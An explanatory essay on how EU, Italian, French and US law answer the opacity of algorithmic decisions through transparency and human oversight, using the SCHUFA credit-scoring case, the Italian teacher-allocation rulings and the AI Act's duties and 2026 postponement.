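# Transparency and human control in AI regulation, and their limits against opacity

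## What makes an AI system opaque, and what do transparency and human control mean?

Banks, employers, courts and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a benefit or a prison sentence. Such a system is opaque when a person who needs to know how it works, or why it produced a certain result, cannot find out or cannot understand the answer. Regulators have responded mainly by demanding transparency and human control. Transparency means making a system's existence, design, data, performance or reasons available to someone. Human control, which EU law calls "human oversight", is the power of a person to understand, check, override or stop the system.

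*OQ v Land Hessen*, a German credit case that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in 2023, involves nearly everything that the terms opacity, transparency and human control refer to. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that rates people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA's score estimates how likely someone is to do a certain thing in future, such as repay a loan. To produce it, the company groups the person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as those others did.

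OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It cited trade secrecy and refused to tell her which characteristics it had counted or how much weight each carried. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

OQ is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. EU law calls the organisation that develops an AI system its provider and the one that uses it its deployer, here roughly SCHUFA and the lender. If a loan officer reviewed the refusal before it went out, that officer was the overseer. OQ wanted an explanation, an account of why the system produced this output for her. The judgment does not depend on whether the software was advanced. The Court refers only to "mathematical and statistical procedures", and a fairly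 simple formula can be as opaque to an applicant as a complex one.

### Three sources of opacity

In a 2016 article on machine learning, the sociologist Jenna Burrell gave the most widely used account of the sources of opacity. She named three: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, lack of technical knowledge, and the way machine-learning algorithms work at scale. She distinguished them because different forms of opacity call for different remedies, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adopts this reasoning in its study of AI governance.

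OQ faced secrecy, since people at SCHUFA knew the weights and chose not to tell her. Organisations keep ordinary software secret too. New York City assigns pupils to schools with a matching algorithm that combines priority rules and random numbers. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) report that officials withhold the details from parents, citing trade secrecy and the fear that parents would "game" the system. Cofone and Strandburg are sceptical of both reasons. They argue that disclosure invites gaming only if the system relies on an imperfect proxy for what it ought to measure, people can easily alter that proxy, and altering it does not make them more deserving. A borrower who starts paying on time after learning that late payments lower her score is not gaming the system, because paying on time makes her more creditworthy.

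Even if SCHUFA had given OQ its source code, she might not have understood it, because reading code is a specialist skill. Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues (2023), in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, think Burrell drew this category too narrowly, because people also need to be able to judge data and other people's claims about AI. They also warn that relying on education to solve the problem can shift scrutiny onto individual users, who must then inform themselves about every system they encounter.

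Machine learning makes systems opaque even to programmers. If a programmer writes a credit rule by hand, such as deducting fifty points for an unpaid bill, a colleague can read the rule and dispute it. A machine-learning system, by contrast, adjusts many numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit past cases. No single weight has to correspond to a reason a loan officer would recognise. Burrell described a mismatch between this mathematics and "human styles of semantic interpretation".

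Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque in practice when a competent engineer could understand it but has no realistic chance to, because it has too many parts or its developers retrain it before anyone can finish reviewing it. It is opaque in principle when no human, developer or user, is in a position to understand it. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually every system that learns from large datasets is opaque in both ways. Cofone and Strandburg think that people often overstate the importance of technical opacity, since a developer can still report the data that went into the system, its objective and its error rate. The two positions are compatible, because an engineer who cannot trace an output through a model may still be able to tell a regulator a great deal about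 that model.

Scholars disagree about how hard each kind is to cure. Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, uses a very similar division into proprietary, complex and natural opacity. He finds the first two familiar to lawyers, because a court can order a company to produce its secrets and experts can explain complicated things. He sees natural opacity, which comes with some deep-learning methods, as the new difficulty. It may require new forms of explanation, an acceptance that some decisions cannot be explained, or a rule that machines should not make such decisions. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) nearly reverses this order. It argues that building explanation into a system can address both technical illiteracy and the complexity of machine learning, while secrecy can be hard to solve and some parties may not want it solved. OQ's experience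 supports the second view of secrecy. She complained to the Hesse data protection commissioner in October 2018, and the Court did not rule until December 2023. Its ruling only settled how a German court should read the law, and did not itself order SCHUFA to disclose anything.

In March 2026, SCHUFA replaced its scoring method, which used 250 criteria according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?*, with one that uses twelve. Each criterion is worth points, which add up to a score between 100 and 999, and SCHUFA shows the consumer and the company the same score. SCHUFA says people can calculate it from their own data without statistical training. In principle, the new method removes most of the secrecy and much of the complexity.

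Complaints continued all the same. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), reviews cases that advice centres recorded between March and May 2026. The centres selected especially striking cases, so the report doesn't show how common they are. Some people could not tell why their rating had dropped when their finances hadn't changed. This may be partly because they can add up the points in the new score but have no formula for the old one to compare it with. One man with more than 300,000 euros in readily available funds and no debts objected to a score of 695, and someone else asked what their home had to do with their finances. Explaining the arithmetic would not satisfy either of them, because they wanted to know why these criteria were a fair basis for judging them.

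### Who is in the dark

The philosopher Vincent Müller treats that second demand as central. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) argues that when a bank's computer turns someone down and the person asks why, they want a justification in terms of reasons and not just a causal story. He builds on a definition by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person lacks access to the steps of the justification and cannot survey them all. Opacity on this definition is a relation between a system and a person, so the same score can be opaque to OQ and clear to a statistician at SCHUFA.

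Müller therefore classifies opacity by who doesn't know the reasons for a decision. In shallow opacity, it is the affected person. The bank tells the applicant that "the system has decided", but it could find out the reasons and explain them if it wanted to, so her ignorance reflects its power over her. In standard or "black box" opacity, the analysts don't know the reasons either, because the system learned its patterns from data and even its programmers cannot say how it arrives at its outputs.

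Deep opacity means that even the best experts, making their best efforts, cannot know. Müller's main example concerns data more than models. Nobody can predict everything a set of records will reveal, because a later method or a combination with another dataset may extract facts that no one was looking for. A borrower who agrees to have her payment history stored therefore cannot know everything she has agreed to, and the company asking for her consent cannot tell her.

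OQ's case is one of shallow opacity, but it differs from the case Müller describes, in which the institution that deals with the applicant could look up its reasons. OQ's lender probably could not, since, as the CJEU noted, a lender in this position generally does not have the information. SCHUFA had the reasons but could decline to explain them because it had not made the decision. The Court closed this gap by holding that the score itself counts as an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

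### What to make transparent, and to whom

Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, define information transparency as the disclosure of information about an AI system, typically so that people can judge its fairness, safety, trustworthiness or compliance with the law. They deny that any fixed list of items satisfies the demand, because users, developers and regulators make different judgements and need different facts for them. Cofone and Strandburg likewise reject the idea that a system is either disclosed or not. An organisation can reveal its training data, its input variables, the weight of each variable, the objective, the code or the error rates, and it can reveal each of these to some audiences and withhold it from others. For a loan, the main possibilities look like this:

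| What someone discloses | What it would reveal in a case like OQ's | Who can do most with it |
|---|---|---|
| The system's use | That a score, and whose score, lay behind the refusal | The applicant |
| Its data | Which records the agency holds on her, and whose histories shaped the formula | The applicant, to correct errors; a regulator, to look for skewed samples |
| Its general logic | Which characteristics count, and how heavily | Applicants, the press and public, competitors |
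| One decision | Why her own score fell short | The applicant and the loan officer |
| Its measured performance | How often the score misjudges people, and which groups it misjudges most | Regulators, the public, the lender |

It is easy to confuse a system's general logic with the reasons for a single decision. Specialists call an explanation of a whole model "global" and an explanation of one prediction "local", and the techniques for producing either vary in reliability. Larsson and colleagues cite Tim Miller's finding that people who ask for a reason usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. OQ would want to know why the lender refused her when it would have accepted somebody else, and she could not learn that from a list of everything the formula takes into account.

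Cofone and Strandburg would first require organisations to disclose a system's performance as an "error profile". For lending, the profile would show how often the system rejects people who would have repaid and how often it approves people who then default, both for the whole population and for each significant group within it. Publishing these rates reveals no trade secrets and does not help applicants game the system. The rates are difficult to measure, because a rejected applicant never gets the chance to show that she would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg therefore accept estimates if the organisation also discloses how it made them, and they treat the inability to produce any as a failing in itself. Even without estimates, the organisation can observe what share of each group the system rejects.

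A disclosure that helps one audience can be nearly useless to another. OQ could not tell from an error rate whether her own refusal was an error, and a regulator could learn almost nothing from the reasons for it about a pattern across thousands of applicants. Where secrecy is justified, a company can show an auditor or public authority what it withholds from competitors.

### Who can approve, intervene or refuse to use the system

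Even if OQ had known everything in that table, she might still have been refused the loan. Someone also has to be able to act on the information, and may do so at one of several points in the process.

With a "human in the loop", the system cannot finish its task until a person approves. For example, a loan officer would confirm each refusal before the bank sent it. With a "human on the loop", the system issues refusals by itself while the officer watches and can step in. Other people exercise control without reviewing individual cases, by deciding whether an organisation uses the system at all. A bank's directors can decline to buy the system, and a legislature can forbid it. Cofone and Strandburg suggest that policymakers might ban the continued use of an algorithm if its deployer cannot supply an error profile. People making these decisions need performance figures far more than the reasons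 for any one refusal.

Wood and Rebera point out that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee control. The person may understand the system poorly, be unable to watch every relevant step, or be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In high-frequency trading, no human is fast enough to intervene. In Wood and Rebera's example of successful control, a security system flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a guard looks at the video, sees no weapon and lets the matter drop. The guard could correct the machine because he had evidence of his own. A loan officer who sees only a score has no such evidence. The German court in OQ's case found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so an officer who signs such refusals is in the loop but seldom changes the result.

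All these people work for the bank or the state. OQ could ask, complain and sue, but she could not stop or override anything. She needed contestability, a person's practical ability to challenge a decision about them and have it changed.

### Coercion and domination

Coercion means making a person do or accept something by leaving her no acceptable alternative. If OQ needs a loan and every lender available to her requires a SCHUFA check, she accepts the scoring because she has no other way to borrow.

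Domination means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not they use it. Suppose SCHUFA can revise its criteria and drop a borrower with an excellent score below a lender's threshold, and neither she nor anyone acting for her can hold it to account. She is dominated because her good standing depends on SCHUFA's goodwill.

Some people in the vzbv report said they felt forced to consider their score before switching to a cheaper provider or signing a contract. Both terms are meant to describe this kind of pressure, but feeling forced does not prove that a person had no acceptable alternative, or that nobody could check the company's power.

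## Why did regulators answer opacity with these two principles?

Legislators developed both principles in the 1970s, when people worried about credit files and government mainframes, and later lawmakers applied them to AI with few changes.

The United States began with disclosure. Its Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covered private agencies that, like SCHUFA, collect information about people and sell it to lenders. A lender that refused someone because of an agency's report had to tell her so and name the agency. If she asked, the agency had to reveal the substance of her file, and it had to reinvestigate entries she disputed. In 1976 Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to give refused applicants a right to the specific reasons for the refusal. Neither act gave anyone the right to have a human make the decision.

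France's data protection law of January 1978 required both human control and transparency. It forbade judges to base any assessment of a person's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. Public agencies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. The next article gave people the right to know and dispute the data and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

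The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended a similar model to all member states. People gained a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and a right to learn the "logic involved". The European Commission worried about such decisions because a computer's result looks objective, and it warned in 1992 that a human decision-maker may therefore give the result too much weight and abdicate responsibility. The drafters therefore knew about automation bias, yet their rule relies on human decision-makers, who are prone to it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, kept both rights.

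In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council made transparency depend on human control. Monterossi's *Algorithmic Decisions and Transparency* describes a challenge to a new law that let public agencies make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The challengers feared that a self-learning system would revise its own rules until the agency no longer understood them. The Council upheld the law only because an agency may not use a system unless the agency always understands it, and how it changes, well enough to explain it in detail to the person affected.

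Guidelines specific to AI followed in 2019. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, asked for enough transparency to let people challenge an outcome, and for safeguards such as the "capacity for human determination". An expert group appointed by the European Commission listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including transparency and human oversight. The group accepted that some models are hard to explain and proposed audits and records as a partial substitute. It also held that the less people can oversee a system, the more testing it needs. In April 2021 the Commission proposed an AI Act with a separate article for each principle.

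### The Italian teachers

The 2019 guidelines were not legally binding. In the same year, Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State (Consiglio di Stato), had to decide what the law required of a ministry whose software had assigned teachers to the wrong places.

A 2015 Italian law authorised a one-off plan to give teachers permanent jobs. Each applicant ranked all the country's provinces by preference, and the education ministry was supposed to follow those preferences, starting with the higher-ranked teachers. The ministry used an algorithm to do the matching. A group of upper-secondary teachers on the Bari lists were assigned to lower-secondary schools in distant provinces, in subjects they had never taught. A few weeks later, in the plan's next phase, teachers who ranked below them got permanent posts near home in the subjects they had asked for. The Bari teachers complained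 that they had received no reasons and that no official had looked at their individual cases.

A court in Rome dismissed the teachers' claim in 2016. On appeal, the Council of State ordered the ministry to reassess their cases without relying on the software's automatic results, and by August 2018 officials had moved them back to upper-secondary schools. In this case, people corrected the software under a court order, and they had the rankings and preference lists to check its results against.

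The final judgment, the Consiglio di Stato's *Sent. 08-04-2019, n. 2270* (2019), also favoured the teachers. The court still thought that agencies should use software for large, repetitive procedures that involve objective data and no judgement, because software is fast and prevents negligence or malice by officials. But people write the rule that the software applies, so it remains an administrative rule and the ordinary principles of administrative law govern it.

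The rule must therefore be "knowable" in every respect, including who wrote it, how they developed it, its priorities and which data count as relevant. The agency must translate the formula into a legal rule that citizens and judges can read. A judge must be able to review the whole process, including how data are entered and whether the rule itself is reasonable. The court found that the results looked irrational and seemed to conflict with the 2015 law. It added that the procedure was invalid even without these flaws, because it was impossible to understand how the software had assigned the posts.

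That ruling did not require a person to take part once the software was running. Monterossi explains that the court placed human involvement earlier, in writing, testing and updating the rule, whereas the regional tribunal in Rome insisted on an official in charge of the procedure. According to the Italian legal site Filodiritto, the tribunal went further in May 2019 and held that decisions based on algorithms were illegitimate in themselves.

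A second group of teachers raised the question again after a 2016 transfer procedure sent them far from home, although posts were free in the provinces they had chosen. They won in the lower court, and the ministry appealed, arguing that its algorithm merely put its directives into mathematical form. The Consiglio di Stato rejected the appeal in *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019). It held that a ministry must show on a technical level that its software follows the law, not just assume it does. The ministry also could not rely on the supplier's confidentiality, because a company that supplies tools for exercising public authority accepts the transparency that this requires.

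The court then drew three principles from EU law. People have a right to know that an automated process concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. The algorithm must not decide alone, and the process must include a human contribution "capable of checking, validating or refuting" the automated decision. The algorithm also must not discriminate, even when people can understand it and a human takes part. *Algoritmico, troppo algoritmico* (Laviola, 2020) credits this ruling with using data protection law to widen the earlier principles.

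The ministry lost because nobody could understand how the posts had been assigned. The demand for a human contribution did not decide the case, and the court did not have to define an adequate human check. Fixed rules can also allocate posts of this kind, and the ministry could have written such rules out. In *Transparency Within the Artificial Administration*, Carloni (2024) welcomes the rulings but doubts that agencies can always meet their standard, because fully tracing a machine-learning system's reasoning is sometimes technically impossible. Italy nevertheless wrote the principles into its public contracts code in 2023.

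### What each principle is for

The oldest reason for disclosure is that files contain mistakes. A credit agency may confuse two people with the same name, and often only the person concerned can spot the error. Human control addresses a different kind of error, which arises when a rule doesn't anticipate someone's situation. Software has no discretion, as the Consiglio di Stato noted in April 2019, so its designers must decide in advance how to handle every possible case, however improbable. They will miss some, and an official can then help the person affected.

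Public law adds a duty to give reasons. Slosser (2022) finds that most legal systems have some form of this duty, which requires officials to state the legal basis for their decisions. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on EU law, describes the duty's purpose as letting people challenge decisions and courts review them. Contestability therefore depends on transparency. The Bari teachers could see that something had gone wrong by comparing their postings with their colleagues', but they couldn't say what had gone wrong without knowing the rule.

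Someone must also answer for the decision. Nobody can discipline a program or vote it out of office, so the Italian court required that each decision be attributable to the authority with the legal power to make it. *AI and transparency* (Aula and Erkkilä, 2024) questions the common assumption that transparency produces this accountability by itself. A company may disclose a harmful practice that no law forbids, and most citizens lack the knowledge or resources to act on what they learn.

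Dignity would support human control even if the software never made a mistake. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has drawn up a convention on AI that protects human dignity and individual autonomy. According to LexBlog's account of the convention's explanatory report, this means that AI should not reduce people to data points and that people should have control over how it affects their lives. On this view, a person with something at stake is owed the attention of someone who can listen to her. An official who signs a refusal without reading it doesn't give her that attention, so dignity justifies human control only if the official considers her case.

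Governments also hope that transparency and oversight will make the public trust AI. This aim is in tension with the others. Aula and Erkkilä point out that trust is about getting people to accept AI, so regulators weigh transparency rules against the goal of wider use. People can also trust an organisation that doesn't deserve it.

### How the two fit together

In the simplest version, the provider tells an official what the system measures and where it tends to fail. The official compares the system's output with the case in front of her and overrules it if the two don't match. She then gives her reasons to the person affected by the decision, who can contest them. The Commission's 2021 proposal followed this order. It asked for systems to be "sufficiently" transparent for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and its next article called for people to oversee the systems.

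Carloni argues that the official needs to understand more than the public does. A citizen may be content with the general logic of a decision, but an official who knows no more than that has no rational basis for rejecting the system's answer and in practice defers to it. The official must also explain the decision to the citizen. Transparency and human control are therefore not independent safeguards, because an official who cannot understand the system can neither explain it nor correct it.

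The Council of Europe adopted its AI convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Article 8 joins the two principles in a single rule, obliging each party to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" that suit the context and the risks. "Oversight" here refers broadly to institutional supervision, such as independent audits, review boards and monitoring authorities, and not specifically to a person who can overrule an individual output. Amoroso, in *Is there a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention*, therefore warns against reading the article as the Italian court's position turned into international law.

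On that reading, a state could satisfy Article 8 by having a well-informed auditor, even if no loan officer could overturn an individual refusal. Disclosure would still inform an overseer, but that overseer would supervise the system as a whole. Amoroso relies on the explanatory report, which the Council of Europe (2024) describes as an aid to understanding the treaty, not an authoritative interpretation of it.

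### Human officials are opaque too

Human decision-makers are partly opaque too, so regulators might seem to be asking more of software than anyone asks of people. Nobody can inspect a loan officer's brain, and she may not know herself why one applicant struck her as more reliable than another. *人工智能系统的规制* (2021), the Chinese translation of a 2018 article by the German legal scholar Thomas Wischmeyer, belongs to a line of thought that treats human opacity as good news for legislators, because lawyers have always dealt with it and have built institutions for the purpose.

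Procedural law requires an official to hear the person affected by a decision and to state reasons that the law recognises, and the person can then appeal. The written reasons commit her office to a position that a court can test against the facts and the law without a causal account of her thinking. Wischmeyer accordingly expects little from explanations produced after the event. He wants reasons at the time of the decision, within a legal procedure in which both sides can exchange views, so that people remain subjects of the digital order rather than its objects. Legislators can set up such a procedure before engineers can explain how opaque systems work.

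*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes the comparison. People who give reasons for a decision tend to hold themselves to those reasons afterwards. A loan officer who says she refused someone for unstable income is under some pressure to treat the next such applicant the same way. A program that generates an explanation is under no such pressure. This objection has force against software that merely prints out reasons, but less where an official adopts the reasons as her own and must defend them, which helps to explain why human control so often accompanies transparency. Even then the comparison is imperfect, because a careless official affects the people who come to her desk, while the Italian ministry's software assigned teachers across the country.

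### The political attraction

Both principles were easy to adopt because the legal rules for applying them already existed. The Consiglio di Stato classified the algorithm as a "computerised administrative act", so the existing rules on publicity, reasonableness and judicial review covered it without a new statute. In 2020 the Rome tribunal applied ordinary rules on access to administrative documents to the source code of software that had run a recruitment competition for school managers. The developer objected that disclosure would ruin its chances of selling the program elsewhere, but Filodiritto reports that the tribunal put transparency first.

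The two principles also let deployment continue. The April 2019 ruling had barred agencies from delegating discretion to software. In December the Consiglio di Stato saw no reason to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions, and in the same judgment it required a human contribution.

An American court had reached a similar compromise in 2016. Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin after a judge consulted COMPAS, a commercial program that had rated him likely to reoffend. Monterossi explains that the state's supreme court found no violation of his right to due process because the score was only one of many considerations. Chesterman recounts in *AI's “Black Box” Problem* that the court also required judges to receive a written warning in future about the software's proprietary nature and the limits of its accuracy. The court relied on this warning and a human judge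 instead of banning COMPAS from sentencing.

European policymakers openly sought both to address AI's risks and to harness its potential. Söderlund (2025), in *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, traces the EU's idea of "trustworthy AI", with transparency as a key component, to this dual aim. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the Commission's expert group, gave a less flattering account in *Der Tagesspiegel* in 2019. His task had been to draft "red lines", including one against AI that people can no longer understand and control. He wrote that industry representatives insisted on removing the phrase "red lines", and the published guidelines used "critical concerns" instead.

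This is one participant's testimony about a document without legal force. It shows that participants understood the difference between requiring AI systems to be understandable and banning those that aren't, but it doesn't show that legislators chose transparency and oversight to protect industry.

### What legislators could have done instead

Regulators could have banned more uses. The French rule of 1978 for judges was a ban, and in 2019 San Francisco forbade its own departments to use facial recognition. A ban has a great advantage over the two principles because it protects people who will never read a disclosure or find a sympathetic official. But it also removes any good the system does, and legislators must specify in advance which uses are intolerable. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have banned only a short list of uses, including some forms of social scoring by public authorities.

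Licensing would require a public authority to examine a system before it could enter the market, as happens with medicines. It can work without explanations or a human reviewer. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. The agency relied on a study of 900 patients, in which the program correctly identified 87.4 per cent of those with the disease at the relevant stage and 89.5 per cent of those without it. Specialists can establish whether the program was right by examining the retina. For decisions about loans, prison sentences or teaching posts, regulators would often have no comparable answer to check against. They would also need expert staff for every sector they licensed.

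Performance standards set a required result and leave the method to the organisation. US agencies adopted a rough one for hiring in 1978. They generally treat a selection rate for one group that is below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group as evidence of adverse impact. An investigator can apply this test to a psychological questionnaire or a neural network without understanding how either works. The difficulty is agreeing on the number. A legislature that fixes an acceptable error rate for benefit decisions must say openly how many people it is willing to see wrongly refused. If it instead requires organisations to disclose the rate, or an official to review each case, it leaves that decision to others. The Commission's 2021 proposal required high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy but gave no figure.

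## What does the law now require?

Two EU laws govern a refusal like OQ's. The GDPR applies to any automated decision that uses personal data, however simple the software. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies only to AI systems and puts most of its duties on a list of "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives the example of credit scoring that denies people a loan. In July 2026 legislators postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027, so someone who is refused a loan today still depends mostly on the GDPR.

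### What the GDPR gives a decision subject

The GDPR places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. Under Article 13, a controller that collects data from a person must tell her what it will use the data for and who will receive it. Article 14 extends this duty to data obtained from other sources, which matters for credit agencies because their records come largely from banks, phone companies and other businesses. Under Article 15, the person can also request this information and a copy of her data, which the controller must normally provide within a month.

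All three articles also require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but they tie this duty to decisions that Article 22 covers. A company whose decisions fall outside Article 22 must still provide the data, but it has no clear duty to explain how it weighed them.

Article 22 of the GDPR keeps the 1995 directive's right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. In OQ's case, the CJEU treated this right as a prohibition in principle. The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it.

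The law makes three exceptions, allowing a controller to automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the controller relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A human therefore intervenes only after the decision is made, and only if the person asks.

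The word "solely" in Article 22 limits all of this. If a person at the bank takes a real part in the decision, the article doesn't apply, and neither does the definite duty to explain the logic. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, that person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a "token gesture" doesn't count. The guidelines set no minimum for how often a reviewer should disagree with the machine or how long a review should take. An organisation can therefore reduce its transparency duties by adding human control, although the two principles are supposed to support each other.

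### When a score is itself a decision

The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's argument that only its customers made decisions. As the National Law Review reports, calculating a score falls under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

*Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, an article in the legal news service Law360, points out that the agency's score fell under Article 22 even though bank staff may have taken part in the lending decisions. Human approval at the bank doesn't exempt the agency if staff nearly always follow the score.

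The test depends on facts, however, and the CJEU relied on the German court's finding about how banks behaved. It gave no figure for how closely a lender must follow a score. An agency in a later case could try to show that its customers often lend to people with poor scores, or that they treat the score as one factor among many. An applicant cannot check such a claim because she sees only her own refusal.

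The ruling still allows credit scoring, but an agency in SCHUFA's position needs one of the three exceptions. A German provision on scoring might have supplied one, but the Court expressed serious doubts that it was compatible with the GDPR and left the question to the court in Wiesbaden.

### What the company must explain

SCHUFA had described its method to OQ only in broad terms. In a February 2025 case about a phone contract worth ten euros a month, the CJEU decided whether such a description is enough.

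An Austrian mobile operator refused a contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. CK asked the agency for meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The agency's answer suggested that her credit was good, which made the refusal harder to understand. The Austrian authorities agreed that the agency had to give her more information, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, declined to act, so she went to court again.

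According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision". The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed account of every step, because she could not follow either. The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For CK, that might mean learning that the agency would have passed her if it had no record of a particular late payment.

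A company can no longer refuse to give a person information simply by citing trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did with OQ. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that a controller that considers the information a trade secret must disclose it to a court or supervisory authority. The court or authority then weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that a national law cannot replace this weighing with a rule that excludes access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision generally did.

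This is a real gain for decision subjects, but it comes slowly. The Vienna court sent its questions to Luxembourg in February 2022, so CK waited three years for the answers, and her case then had to go back to Vienna. She may also learn little more than she knew before, apart from a judge's assurance that the agency applied its method properly.

### Who owes what under the AI Act

The AI Act treats AI systems much as EU law treats other products, so most of its duties run from the company that makes a system to the company that uses it. The decision subject comes late in the chain. For a use such as credit scoring, five articles matter most:

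| Article | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | Instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and limits | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Provider | The deployer's overseers | A system they can understand, monitor, override and stop | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Overseers, authorities, workers and decision subjects | Competent overseers, records, and notice that the system is in use | 2 December 2027 |
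| 50 | Provider and deployer | People who deal with AI systems or see their output | Notices and labels | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | Deployer | Decision subject | An explanation of the system's role and of the decision | 2 August 2026, though its practical effect is uncertain |

Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires information quite close to the error profile that Cofone and Strandburg want. The instructions must state the level of accuracy the deployer can expect and the circumstances that may reduce it. "When appropriate", they must also report how the system performs on particular groups. But the bank receives these instructions, and Article 13 gives the applicant no right to read them. An agency could tell a bank that its score is less reliable for people who have recently moved to Germany, and an applicant who had just arrived might never find out.

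Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

That clause requires the provider only to supply a system that enables overseers to stay aware of automation bias. It does not require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors, or to change the overseers' work if they don't. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with two causes of the bias, the system's design and the context in which people use it. They also think the awareness duty will be hard to enforce. For example, a provider can print a warning in the manual, but the bank using the system decides how many files a loan officer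 has to clear in an hour.

Article 14 also leaves its central terms open. It requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system and that oversight suits the risks, but it doesn't say what error rate or review time is enough. The Act leaves such details to technical standards drafted by European standardisation organisations, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply. Engineers and company representatives on standards committees will therefore help decide how much human control the law requires. Article 14 gives a number only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators may waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate.

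Article 26 sets out the bank's own duties. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if it has reason to think that its use puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. The bank is otherwise free to organise its staff, and it can meet the duty to monitor the system by following the internal governance rules of financial services law. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. This duty would apply whether a loan officer uses a score or the system refuses a loan automatically, but the bank need only disclose that it is using such a system.

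Article 50 deals with a different worry, that people will mistake a machine for a person or a fabricated image for a real one. According to the European Commission, providers must design systems so that people know when they are interacting with AI, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition. They must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it or taken editorial control. A loan applicant using a bank's chatbot must be told that it is a chatbot, unless that is obvious, but Article 50 does not entitle her to know why she was turned down.

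Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. These must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes based on the system's output, so a bank can't avoid it by having an officer sign. But the right is limited to high-risk uses and to decisions that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

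A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the practical effect to be limited because Article 86 is secondary to the GDPR. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC hopes for more and insists that the explanation must let consumers challenge a decision effectively. Article 86's wording doesn't guarantee that. A bank might argue that it complied by telling an applicant that the score counted heavily and that her income and existing debts were the other main elements. She would still not know what had produced the score, and Article 86 gives her no right to have the decision changed.

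### What changed in 2026

The amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted on 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. It postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators said they did this because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. People lost sixteen months of protection partly because the duties depended on standards that committees hadn't finished writing.

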